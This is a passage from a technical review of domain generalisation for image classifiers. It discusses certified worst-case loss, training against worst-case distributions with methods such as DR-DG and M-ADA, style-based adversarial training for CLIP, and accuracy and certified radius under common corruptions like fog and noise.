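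The squared distance between two samples is also larger, on average, than the true value. The unit ρ_adv does not have this bias because it involves no matching between samples, so normalised distances of unseen domains are likely to be too high, possibly including the 1.2 reported for the G2DM model. Splitting held-out source pictures into two halves and computing the distance between them provides a simple check. If that distance is close to the one computed for the new domain, the new domain's distance is mostly sampling error.

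Mehra, Zhang and Hamm also tried a formula that needs only the means and covariances of the features. In one dimension, the squared distance between two Gaussians is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. The formula was somewhat less informative than full matching, with a correlation of −0.60 instead of −0.75 when choosing between architectures for cartoons. For non-Gaussian distributions, it gives a lower bound on the distance. Like the distance without labels, it can show that a domain is outside the ball but not that it is inside.

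### Checks with a small labelled sample

Suppose a hospital deploys a tumour classifier and has experts label 200 randomly chosen scans. The most useful thing to compute is the error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 20 of the 200, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its error rate at this hospital is at most 18.7%. This bound requires no radius or assumptions about features.

The same sample cannot establish that the hospital lies inside a ball. Like cross-entropy, squared distances have no upper limit, so a few unusual scans can dominate the average. Suppose one scan in 200 lies 100 units from its match in the source. Such scans add 50 to the mean squared distance, but a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

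The labels do allow a rough diagnosis. Comparing class shares shows whether tumours are more common than in the source data, and comparing the average features of each class shows whether the scans themselves have changed. For unlabelled scans that arrive later, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring distance in the features of a pretrained network without fine-tuning. This method mistook only 0.9% of images from foreign domains for in-distribution images, but it made the same mistake with 79.7% of images showing new classes within the familiar domain.

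The 200 scans can also serve as the centre of a new ball. The distance from the original sources then no longer matters, and the radius only has to cover how far the hospital's data may later drift, for example after a change of scanner. The certified error around the new centre must include an allowance of 8.7 percentage points for sampling error. The hospital still has to guess the size of the drift, but the drift is likely to be smaller than the difference between hospitals.

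## How training against worst-case distributions changes certified loss

Cert-DG measures a network's worst-case loss without changing the network. Lowering that loss requires training the network on data altered to be as hard for it as possible. Researchers first tried this with a single source domain and judged the results only by accuracy. Mehra and colleagues later combined this training with alignment methods and certified the trained networks.

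### Training on invented domains

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, change the pixels of each training picture so that its loss rises while its features stay close to where they were. For a source picture x₀ with label y, they search for the picture x that maximises

ℓ(x, y) − (γ/2)‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖²

where g(x) is the feature vector of x. They then train the network to lower the average of this maximum. Because the penalty applies to features and not to pixels, a grey digit can turn coloured at little cost if the network's features hardly react to colour.

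The method alternates between ordinary training and adding altered pictures to the training set. It makes these by taking a sample of pictures and changing each one with 15 steps of gradient ascent, keeping the old labels. Later rounds can start from pictures altered in earlier rounds, so the new pictures can drift further from the source each time. The penalty γ stays fixed throughout. Because the size of the shift is unknown in advance, Volpi and colleagues also train seven networks with γ between 1 and 0.000001. For each test picture, they use the prediction of the most confident network.

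They show that for large γ the objective is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty proportional to

‖w_y − Σ p_j w_j‖² / γ

where w_j is the head's weight vector for class j and p_j is the probability the network gives that class. With two classes, the numerator is (1 − p)²‖w₁ − w₂‖², where p is the probability of the correct class. A network can reduce this penalty by becoming more confident in its right answers or by shrinking the weights of its head. Preparing for small shifts can therefore make a network more confident, although preparing for large ones tends to do the opposite.

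Qiao, Zhao and Peng (2020), in *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization*, argue that the penalty on feature movement keeps the invented pictures too close to the source. Their method, M-ADA, adds a reward for pictures that look unfamiliar. It uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An auto-encoder trained on source pictures rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so M-ADA searches for the picture that maximises

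ℓ(x, y) − (α/2)‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖² + β‖x − V(x)‖²

where V(x) is the rebuilt picture. The intended set contains distributions that are close to the source in features but at least a certain distance away in pixels. M-ADA also changes how the network learns from the invented domains. It takes a trial training step on the source, measures how well the resulting network does on the invented domains, and bases the real step on both losses.

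Qiao and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested them on four other digit collections: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (digits on coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (scanned handwriting). The table gives accuracy in per cent. GUD is their name for the method of Volpi and colleagues.

| Training method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
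|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.8 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| GUD | 35.5 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| M-ADA without the reward for unfamiliar pictures | 37.3 | 61.4 | 45.6 | 77.4 | 55.4 |
| M-ADA without the penalty on feature movement | 41.4 | 67.3 | 47.9 | 78.2 | 58.7 |
| M-ADA | 42.6 | 67.9 | 49.0 | 78.5 | 59.5 |

Removing the reward lowers M-ADA's score by 4.1 points on average, while removing the penalty, which keeps the generated data inside a ball, lowers it by only 0.8. M-ADA's advantage therefore seems to come more from varied training images than from guarding against the worst distribution within a set distance.

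Neither method improved accuracy much on USPS, the dataset most like MNIST. In Volpi and colleagues' own experiments, accuracy on USPS fell. They suggest that worst-case training helps a network on distant domains but somewhat reduces its accuracy on near ones, and the same trade-off appears in the later work.

Neither paper certifies its trained networks. Both describe the objective as a guarantee over nearby distributions, but they fix the penalty in advance, search by gradient ascent through the whole network, and report only test-set performance. Peng, Qiao and Zhao later added uncertainty estimates to M-ADA in *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (2021).

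### How DR-DG works

DR-DG, the training method of Mehra and colleagues, perturbs feature vectors instead of images. It adjusts γ during training, so the user can choose a radius. Each pass through the data has four steps.

1. Use the Carlini–Wagner attack to measure ρ_adv, the unit of normalised distance, in the current features. Set the radius to ρ = F × ρ_adv, where the user chooses F.
2. For each batch, apply Cert-DG's updates to the feature vectors and to γ several times.
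3. Compute the average cross-entropy of the moved vectors, and add it to the loss of an alignment method such as Wasserstein matching. That second loss already includes the ordinary loss on the source pictures.
4. Take a training step that lowers the total, changing the weights of the whole network.

In step 4, the printed algorithm treats the moved vectors as stored data. Taken literally, this would mean that only the linear head learns from them, because stored numbers do not depend on the earlier layers. The appendix instead describes tracking displacements. If each moved vector is the picture's current feature vector plus a stored displacement, the earlier layers learn from it too.

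The search adds little training time because it involves only the linear head. On PACS, 20 ascent steps per batch added about three seconds to each pass. With Wasserstein matching, Mehra and colleagues could carry the displacements over from one pass to the next. On PACS and VLCS, the other methods changed the features too quickly for this and needed more steps per batch.

### Certified loss and accuracy after DR-DG

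Mehra and colleagues tested F at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on Rotated MNIST, and at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on PACS. The sources were again digits at 0° and 15° for Rotated MNIST, and cartoons and sketches for PACS. The table shows the certified loss at each unseen domain's distance, with accuracy on that domain in brackets.

| Training method | Digits at 30° | Digits at 45° | Art paintings | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
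| Wasserstein matching | 1.87 (92.1%) | 3.76 (65.6%) | 2.63 (73.2%) | 2.14 (91.6%) |
| with DR-DG, smallest F | 0.85 (89.6%) | 2.02 (61.1%) | 2.21 (71.5%) | 1.87 (85.9%) |
| with DR-DG, middle F | 0.80 (88.3%) | 1.78 (54.3%) | 2.12 (69.6%) | 1.60 (87.1%) |
| with DR-DG, largest F | 0.87 (86.9%) | 1.77 (54.5%) | 1.53 (74.2%) | 1.27 (89.4%) |
| G2DM | 4.54 (93.9%) | 7.21 (70.6%) | 11.57 (75.7%) | 11.23 (89.6%) |
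| with DR-DG, smallest F | 3.27 (93.2%) | 5.34 (69.2%) | 9.61 (69.1%) | 9.51 (84.4%) |
| with DR-DG, middle F | 2.24 (90.4%) | 4.06 (63.7%) | 9.59 (67.2%) | 9.45 (89.4%) |
| with DR-DG, largest F | 1.48 (87.9%) | 2.84 (60.1%) | 8.26 (70.7%) | 8.29 (85.7%) |
| Equal probability for every class | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

DR-DG lowered the certified loss in all 24 cases and the accuracy in 23 of them. The largest drop in accuracy was 11.3 points, for Wasserstein matching on 45° digits. Accuracy rose only for Wasserstein matching on art paintings at the largest F, by one point. That rise may be chance, since the results include no measure of variation between training runs and accuracy can change unevenly with F. For example, G2DM's accuracy on photos rises from 84.4% to 89.4% and then falls to 85.7% as F increases.

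A larger F usually gives a lower certified loss, but for Wasserstein matching on 30° digits the middle value gives the lowest. Mehra and colleagues say that training with a large radius improves the worst case far from the sources but can raise the loss close to them.

They also emphasise that DR-DG narrows the gap between certified and measured loss, which in their view makes benchmark results more representative of other domains at the same distance. However, some of the narrowing comes from higher measured loss. For Wasserstein matching on 30° digits, the gap shrank from 1.61 to 0.26 at the largest F, and 0.35 of that change came from the measured loss rising from 0.26 to 0.61. Measured loss rose in all twelve cases for Wasserstein matching, while the changes for G2DM were mixed.

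Mehra and colleagues found that DR-DG lowered certified loss for all four training methods on all three datasets. The gap between certified and measured loss remained much smaller for Wasserstein matching than for the other methods. CDAN did slightly better than G2DM and trained more stably with DR-DG. They show the results for CDAN, V-REx and VLCS as curves.

Assigning equal probability to all K classes gives a baseline certified loss of ln K at any radius. Only one of the eight certified losses without DR-DG is below this baseline, compared with 12 of the 24 with DR-DG. Ten of those 12 are for Wasserstein matching. On PACS, every G2DM figure is more than four times the baseline, so by certified loss alone, G2DM would rank below a network that ignores the image.

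DR-DG greatly reduces the certified loss on digits. But even the lowest loss in the table, 0.80, is above ln 2 (about 0.69), so none of these results guarantees any accuracy.

### Three reasons certified loss can fall

The first possible reason is that errors have become harder to cause at a given distance, which flattens the worst-case curve. This is the desired improvement. In the earlier five-point example, making all the points equally far from their nearest errors would lower the certified error from 55% to 26% at the same normalised distance.

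Certified loss can also fall because the unseen domain has moved closer to the sources, even if the worst-case curve stays the same. Each figure in the table applies at the domain's distance in that network's own features, and training changes those features. The normalised distance can also shrink without the domain moving, because it is measured in units of ρ_adv, which increases with wider margins.

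The third is that the network has become less confident. Its mistakes then cost less, but it may make just as many of them.

The earlier two-class case, in which every source vector is equally far from the decision boundary, shows how the last two effects combine. The table gives worst-case losses for two values of the correct class's lead over the other class.

| | Domain at normalised distance 1 | Domain at normalised distance 0.5 |
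|---|---|---|
| Loss with a lead of 10 | 2.50 | 0.63 |
| Loss with a lead of 5 | 1.26 | 0.32 |
| Worst-case error with either lead | 100% | 25% |

If training halves both the lead and the domain's distance, certified loss falls from 2.50 to 0.32. Halving the lead alone would halve the loss, and halving the distance alone would cut it to a quarter, but only the change in distance reduces the number of possible errors.

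Mehra and colleagues provide some evidence on the first two reasons. When they plot certified loss against normalised distance, DR-DG lowers the curve at most distances, so the improvement does not come only from domains moving closer. They also find that corrupted versions of the source pictures lie closer to the sources after DR-DG, so this movement probably contributes too. But they do not list the distances of the unseen domains, and a lower curve could reflect lower confidence.

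The effect of confidence could be very large for G2DM. Suppose we divide all the class scores of the network trained without DR-DG by 2. Every prediction and every distance stays the same. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so the new loss on any vector is at most the average of the old loss and ln K. The same bound holds for the worst-case loss. If the published figures are true upper bounds, halving the scores gives the following results on PACS.

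| | Art paintings | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| G2DM: certified loss | 11.57 | 11.23 |
| G2DM with DR-DG, largest F: certified loss | 8.26 | 8.29 |
| G2DM with halved scores: certified loss at most | 6.76 | 6.59 |
| G2DM with DR-DG, largest F: accuracy | 70.7% | 85.7% |
| G2DM with halved scores: accuracy | 75.7% | 89.6% |

Halving the scores needs no retraining, keeps the original accuracy and gives a lower certified loss than DR-DG does. It may raise the measured loss on art paintings, but to no more than 1.55. A lower certified loss is therefore not by itself evidence of greater robustness for G2DM on PACS. The argument is weaker for digits, because the limit on the loss never falls below ln K, however large the divisor, and so cannot account for the figures that are lower than the baseline. Dividing the scores might still explain some of them, because the true effect can be larger than the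 limit shows.

Loss divided by error rate, the rough measure of confidence used earlier, fell on all four domains for G2DM at the largest F, for example from 4.8 to 3.6 on art paintings. This suggests that the network was less confident when it was wrong. For Wasserstein matching the ratio rose on three of the four, but that could be because the network was less certain of its correct answers. On 30° digits it is right 87% of the time. If it gave the correct digit a probability of 75% each of those times, its correct answers would account for 0.25 of its total loss of 0.61.

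Three measurements would tell the explanations apart.

- **Both curves at the same distances.** Certifying the new network at the domain's old normalised distance shows how much the curve has changed. The remaining difference comes from the change in distance. Reporting the domain's distance and ρ_adv separately, each divided by the spread of the source features, would also show whether the domain had moved or the margins had widened.
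- **Certified error.** It does not depend on confidence, so a fall at a fixed distance means that errors have become harder to cause.
- **Certified loss after rescaling.** One can divide each network's scores by the constant that gives the lowest loss on held-out source pictures, and then certify both networks. If the difference disappears, it was mostly due to confidence.

Replacing the gradient search with the upper bound based on ln Σ exp(a_j) would also help. The search is more likely to miss distant errors when a network is very confident, so the figures without DR-DG could be too low. The true improvement would then be larger than the table shows.

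### A radius that grows with the margins

The way DR-DG sets its radius ρ favours lower confidence. Within one pass, ρ is fixed, so the network can lower its worst-case loss by widening its margins. But wider margins make ρ_adv larger at the start of the next pass, and since ρ is F times ρ_adv, the ball expands in proportion. Wider margins therefore bring no lasting reduction in the objective unless they also become more even.

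In the two-class case with equal margins, the worst-case loss at F = 1 depends only on the lead of the correct class.

| Lead of the correct class | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss at F = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.01 |

The total is lowest when the lead is about 2.3, which gives the correct class a probability of 91%. A network in this situation minimises the objective by becoming less confident, while its worst-case error at that radius stays at 100%.

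Real features are less uniform, so DR-DG can also improve by making the margins more even. The alignment loss also shapes the features. Still, two of the three settings for Rotated MNIST use F of at least 1, where the ball always contains a distribution on which the network gets everything wrong. A radius tied to the spread of the source features would still reward wider margins, but training would then have to stop the network from shrinking or stretching that spread unevenly.

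### The objection that the set is too large

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) question whether worst-case training helps classification at all. They consider balls defined by f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Hellinger distance. If the set of distributions is too broad, the classifier that is best in the worst case is the one that is best on the training distribution.

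The worst-case error in a Hellinger ball depends only on the source error and the radius. At a radius of 0.1, a source error of 5% gives a worst-case error of 13%, and a source error of 10% gives 20%. The classifier with the lower source error also has the lower worst-case error at every radius until both reach 100%. Training to minimise the worst-case error therefore selects the same classifier as training to minimise the source error.

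One reply is to use a Wasserstein ball, where the distance to the decision boundary matters as well as the source error. Worst-case training at a fixed radius can therefore select head B over head A in the earlier example, even though the two have the same ordinary error.

This reply is less convincing when the radius is a multiple F of ρ_adv. If all correctly classified points are equally far from an error, the worst-case error for F up to 1 again depends only on the source error and F. For F of 1 or more, it is 100% for every network, so it can't be used to choose between them. DR-DG minimises cross-entropy, which still varies between networks, but part of that variation comes only from differences in confidence.

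Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* that researchers have also raised the objection against Wasserstein balls, arguing that the set is too flexible. The paper lists several attempts to restrict the set, including one that uses unlabelled data to rule out implausible distributions and others based on the geometry of the data.

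A smaller set does not guarantee better results. GroupDRO considers only mixtures of the source domains, which is about as small as a worst-case set can be. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, it averages 60.7% accuracy over five benchmarks with a ResNet-50, while ordinary training averages 63.9%. The set has to exclude harmful but unrealistic distributions and still include something like the unseen domain.

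Enlarging the set of distributions can lower accuracy on unaltered data. Liu and colleagues used an attacker that alters images in pixel space and may also change each image's weight. Raising the limit on weight changes from 0 to 0.2 reduced overfitting but lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 84.8% to 80.4%.

### Worst-case styles for CLIP

Cheng and colleagues apply worst-case training to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. They leave CLIP's weights unchanged and train only prompts, which are short sequences of numbers inserted among its inputs. One part of their method, Worst Explicit Representation Alignment (WERA), limits adversarial changes to changes in style.

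WERA works on the features just after the first layer of the image encoder. It replaces the mean and spread of each feature channel with a mixture of values from other pictures in the same batch. These statistics carry much of a picture's style, so the change should leave its content recognisable. The attacker chooses the mixture to maximise

ℓ(z′, y) − γ‖z′ − z‖²

where z and z′ are the final feature vectors of the original and the restyled picture. After ten steps of this search, WERA trains the image prompts on both versions, giving the restyled one a weight of 40%. A further term keeps the features close to those of the original CLIP.

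The formula is again the robust surrogate, but the attacker chooses from a set much smaller than a ball. The attacker can move features straight towards the decision boundary only if some mixture of styles in the batch moves them that way.

The table shows WERA's contribution by comparing versions of the method that differ only in whether they use it. It gives average accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and TerraIncognita. Some versions also adjust the prediction using prototypes, which are average feature vectors for each class in each source domain.

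| Version | Without WERA | With WERA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image prompts | 76.69% | 77.49% | 0.80 |
| Image prompts and prototypes | 77.18% | 77.81% | 0.63 |
| Image and text prompts | 77.51% | 78.28% | 0.77 |
| Image and text prompts, and prototypes | 77.97% | 78.73% | 0.76 |

Cheng and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 10 percentage points on TerraIncognita, but those gains also include the effect of adding the trained image prompts. Adding WERA when image and text prompts are already in use raises accuracy by 1.5 points on TerraIncognita, which consists of wildlife photographs from four camera locations, and by 0.45 points on PACS, where accuracy is already 97%.

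Another test separated the effect of the worst-case search from that of restyling. With image and text prompts, mixing styles in fixed proportions raised the average from 77.51% to 77.68%, while choosing the proportions adversarially raised it to 78.28%. Most of the gain came from searching for the worst style, which is some evidence that worst-case training can help classification. But the effect is small, and CLIP's original training data may have included similar pictures. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that changing only means and spreads may miss more complex shifts.

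The WERA paper states two theorems about the worst-case loss in a Wasserstein ball but reports no certified loss. The theorems assume an exact maximum over the whole ball, whereas WERA searches only among mixtures of styles, so the loss it finds could be far below the worst case.

The versions without prototypes would be fairly easy to certify because they score each class by the dot product of the image's feature vector and a fixed text vector, which amounts to a linear head. Cert-DG and the exact formula for certified error would both apply. Comparing versions with and without WERA would show whether training against a narrow set of styles also makes errors harder to cause in the full ball.

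## Accuracy under common corruptions

Common corruptions are standard ways of degrading an image, such as adding noise, blur or fog. They provide many more test domains than the four in PACS or VLCS, so they can help test whether networks trained against worst-case distributions are also more accurate on corrupted images. The results depend on the type of corruption and on the radius used in training.

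### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet images, spanning noise, blur, weather, and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 test sets. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. It also has four extra corruptions for choosing training settings, and some studies include these in their averages. Networks are not meant to be trained on the test corruptions.

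*MNIST-C* (2019) describes a similar benchmark for handwritten digits, with 15 corruptions selected from 31 candidates. The corruptions raised the error rates of convolutional networks by up to 1,000%. *RECAP* (2026) builds its own version of MNIST-C by applying ImageNet-C's methods to digits at five severities, so MNIST-C results are not always comparable across papers.

The simplest score is the mean accuracy over all corruptions and severities. Another is the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios. If a network has an error of 30% under noise and 20% under changed brightness, while AlexNet has 60% and 25%, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.8, so the mCE is 0.65. Qiao and colleagues divide by the error of an ordinarily trained network instead, so their mCE is on a different scale.

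*DINOv3* (2025) reports the best robustness on ImageNet-C in its comparison. DINOv3 learns features from unlabelled images, and only a linear classifier on top of them is trained on ImageNet. Small models still do poorly on newer benchmarks with other corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers at the highest severity, using techniques that reduce computation. With the better technique, their accuracy averages 51% and 49% on ImageNet-C-bar, and 43% and 42% on ImageNet-3DCC. Bit errors, one of the ImageNet-3DCC corruptions, reduce their accuracy to about 16% and 17%.

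Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same type of network. With ordinary training, a ResNet-18 reaches 68.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) but 74.6% in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021). That difference is larger than many of the improvements reported for new methods, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

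### Corrupted pictures as unseen domains

Mehra and colleagues use corruptions because raising the severity of a corruption moves the test set further from the source domains, so a single corruption gives test domains at different distances. Corruptions also resemble some of the changes that a deployed model may encounter, although Mehra and colleagues stress that corruptions cover only a small part of all possible domains.

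Corrupting a picture leaves its label unchanged, so the class proportions stay the same and the Wasserstein distance between the clean and corrupted test sets is finite. Matching each picture with its own corrupted copy gives a valid transport plan, so this distance is at most the root mean square distance between the paired feature vectors. This bound is enough to prove that the corrupted test set lies inside a ball around the clean one, which is much harder to prove for photos and sketches.

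Kireev and colleagues compared pixel distance with LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a trained network. LPIPS rose more steadily with corruption severity than pixel distance did, and it correlated better with the error rate.

### DR-DG on corrupted pictures

Mehra and colleagues corrupted held-out pictures from the source domains. They used nine corruptions for the digits: shot noise, impulse noise, glass blur, shear, scaling, translation, fog, spatter and elastic distortion. For PACS and VLCS they used twelve: four kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, spatter, contrast, brightness, saturation and elastic distortion.

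Networks trained with DR-DG were slightly less accurate on the corrupted images than networks trained by the same alignment method alone. Mehra and colleagues say that the drop in accuracy is not significant and that improving accuracy under corruption was not their main aim. They present the results as plots without summary statistics, so it is hard to compare the drop in accuracy with the fall in certified loss. The plots do suggest one benefit for Wasserstein matching on Rotated MNIST, where the loss varied much less from one corruption to another after DR-DG.

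The corrupted sets also moved closer to the sources in feature space, but this didn't make the networks more accurate. Because of this shift, comparing the networks at equal distances means the DR-DG network is tested on more severe corruption. Comparing them at equal severity avoids this problem and is closer to what a user needs to know.

### Adversarial augmentation on CIFAR-10-C

Earlier methods that generate new training images from a single source domain had clearer gains. Qiao and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on 19 corruptions. Their method, M-ADA, beat ordinary training by 2.7 percentage points at the lowest severity and by 9.4 at the highest. Its mCE relative to ordinary training was 0.82.

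The table gives accuracy in per cent at the highest severity. GUD is the method of Volpi and colleagues. The third column of numbers is for M-ADA without its reward for unfamiliar pictures.

| Corruption | Ordinary | GUD | M-ADA without the reward | M-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 35.4 | 36.9 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| Impulse noise | 25.7 | 22.3 | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| Glass blur | 49.4 | 53.5 | 60.6 | 61.6 |
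| Defocus blur | 53.7 | 56.4 | 44.7 | 61.2 |
| Zoom blur | 60.0 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 68.0 |
| Frost | 61.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| Fog | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| All 19 corruptions | 56.2 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 65.6 |

Without the reward, M-ADA helps greatly with noise but does worse than ordinary training on defocus and zoom blur. GUD does worse than ordinary training on impulse noise but better on these two blurs. Searching for high-loss images therefore does not reliably help with either noise or blur, and the result depends on which images the search produces.

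Qiao and colleagues report separate results for only 12 of the 19 corruptions. M-ADA's gain averages 11.7 points on those 12, so it must average about 5.6 points on the other seven to match the reported overall average. Those seven include contrast and brightness, which are among the corruptions on which this kind of training tends to do worst.

*Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (2020) introduces ME-ADA, which modifies the search by rewarding images about which the network is uncertain. The table shows mean accuracy over four network designs.

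| Training method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| Volpi and colleagues' method | 75.1% | 48.6% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures | 76.5% | 47.4% |
| ME-ADA | 80.5% | 52.3% |

The gain from Volpi and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10-C also depends on the network design, ranging from 0.5 points for a DenseNet to 6.6 for a WideResNet. ME-ADA raised accuracy by about 25 points on glass blur and on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. It lowered accuracy only on fog, brightness and contrast, and the drops were small.

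### The training radius

Adversarial training changes each training image by at most a fixed distance ε to raise its loss, then trains on the changed image. Many researchers had concluded that it does not help with common corruptions. Kireev and colleagues point out that these researchers had used existing robust networks without adjusting ε.

When ε limits the change to any one pixel value, the usual choice on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained at that radius scored 73.8% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly less than with ordinary training. When trained at 1/255, it scored 82.7%. The table shows the effect of the radius when ε limits the Euclidean distance between images instead.

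| Corruption | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
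| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy is highest at ε = 0.1. About two-thirds of the gain over ordinary training comes from the three noise corruptions. Accuracy on the other twelve improves by only 3.6 points on average, because losses on fog and contrast cancel many of the gains. The best radius depends on the corruption. Among the values tested, accuracy is highest at 0.05 for frost and at 0.5 for impulse noise, while accuracy on fog and contrast is highest without adversarial training.

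The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C typically change a picture by a distance about ten times the best ε. Training against small worst-case changes can therefore help with much larger ordinary ones, even when the corrupted pictures lie outside the certified set. Kireev and colleagues suggest that when the nearest error is farther away, errors in random directions tend to be farther away too.

Adversarial training helps much less on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, where it raises mean accuracy under corruption from 47.5% to 48.4%. The change in accuracy by severity shows a trade-off between small and large shifts.

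| Training method | Clean | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 70.9% | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean distance | 86.3% | 70.1% | 47.8% | 27.9% |
| Fast PAT | 71.5% | 61.7% | 45.7% | 29.1% |

Fast PAT, which limits LPIPS distance, has by far the lowest accuracy on clean images but the highest at severity 5. It uses a larger network, so the comparison is not exact. The pattern fits the trade-off that Mehra and colleagues describe for DR-DG at large radii.

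Of the methods compared, Kireev and colleagues' RLAT is the closest to DR-DG. It perturbs the features at several layers directly, whether or not any image could produce the perturbed features. RLAT scored 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on the ImageNet-100 version, slightly better than adversarial training on pixels. It averaged 84.0% on CIFAR-10-C over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain its advantage there.

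RLAT can also improve accuracy when combined with ordinary data augmentation. AugMix, which combines several altered versions of each picture, scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C when training also required consistent predictions across the versions. Adding RLAT raised this to 89.6%. However, RLAT did not improve accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects. It scored 33.1%, compared with 33.2% for ordinary training. Higher accuracy under corruption is therefore weak evidence of higher accuracy under changes of style like those in PACS.

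### Certified networks in fog

A network can have a strong certificate on clean pictures and a weak one on corrupted pictures. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, tested this with randomised smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times and returns the most common prediction. If the base network gives that prediction with probability at least p, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

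σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This is a pointwise certificate, so Sun and colleagues average the radius over the test pictures, counting wrong predictions as zero. With σ = 0.25 and their 100,000 noise samples per picture, the largest radius they could certify was about 0.95.

The table gives the average certified radius on CIFAR-10-C. The first network trained on pictures with added noise. The second also used a penalty for inconsistent predictions and FourierMix, an augmentation method that changes patterns of every size in a picture.

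| Test pictures | Noise training | With FourierMix and the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.528 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.517 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.432 |
| Glass blur | 0.346 | 0.470 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.275 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.220 |

Gaussian noise hardly affects the first network's average certified radius, but fog reduces it by 59% and contrast changes by 70%. Sun and colleagues also tested SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training, and MACER, which trains directly for a larger certified radius. Both increased the radius on clean pictures but showed the same sharp decline under weather and contrast corruptions. Other networks kept high accuracy on these corrupted pictures, so the difficulty of recognising them does not fully explain the decline.

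FourierMix helps, but not all of the improvement comes from more varied training images. Noise training with a simpler consistency penalty already raises the certified radius to 0.235 in fog and 0.185 under contrast changes, which is more than half the improvement. Even the best network's radius falls by about half in fog.

The choice of benchmark can also change the ranking of methods. AutoAugment, which searches for useful image transformations, had a larger average radius than noise training on CIFAR-10-C (0.372 against 0.363) but a smaller one on CIFAR-10-C-bar (0.304 against 0.314). Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the overlap between AutoAugment's transformations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

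### Why noise and contrast have opposite effects

The usual explanation concerns spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. Photographs contain little high-frequency variation, while random noise is equally strong at every frequency, so noise changes fine detail most. Training against small perturbations makes a network rely less on fine detail. This helps with both noise and blur, since blur removes fine detail. Fog mainly alters low frequencies, which the network now relies on more.

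Two experiments support this. Sun and colleagues added single-frequency patterns of equal strength to test images. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies but was large for high ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks can learn to rely on low-frequency patterns that fog disrupts. Removing low-frequency components raised accuracy in mild fog by up to 40%.

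However, frequency does not explain all the results. Sun and colleagues put brightness, frost and snow in the same low-frequency group as fog and contrast. In Kireev and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training at ε = 0.1 improved accuracy on frost and snow and lowered it by only 1.3 points on brightness. The large losses were on fog and contrast, which both reduce the differences between pixels.

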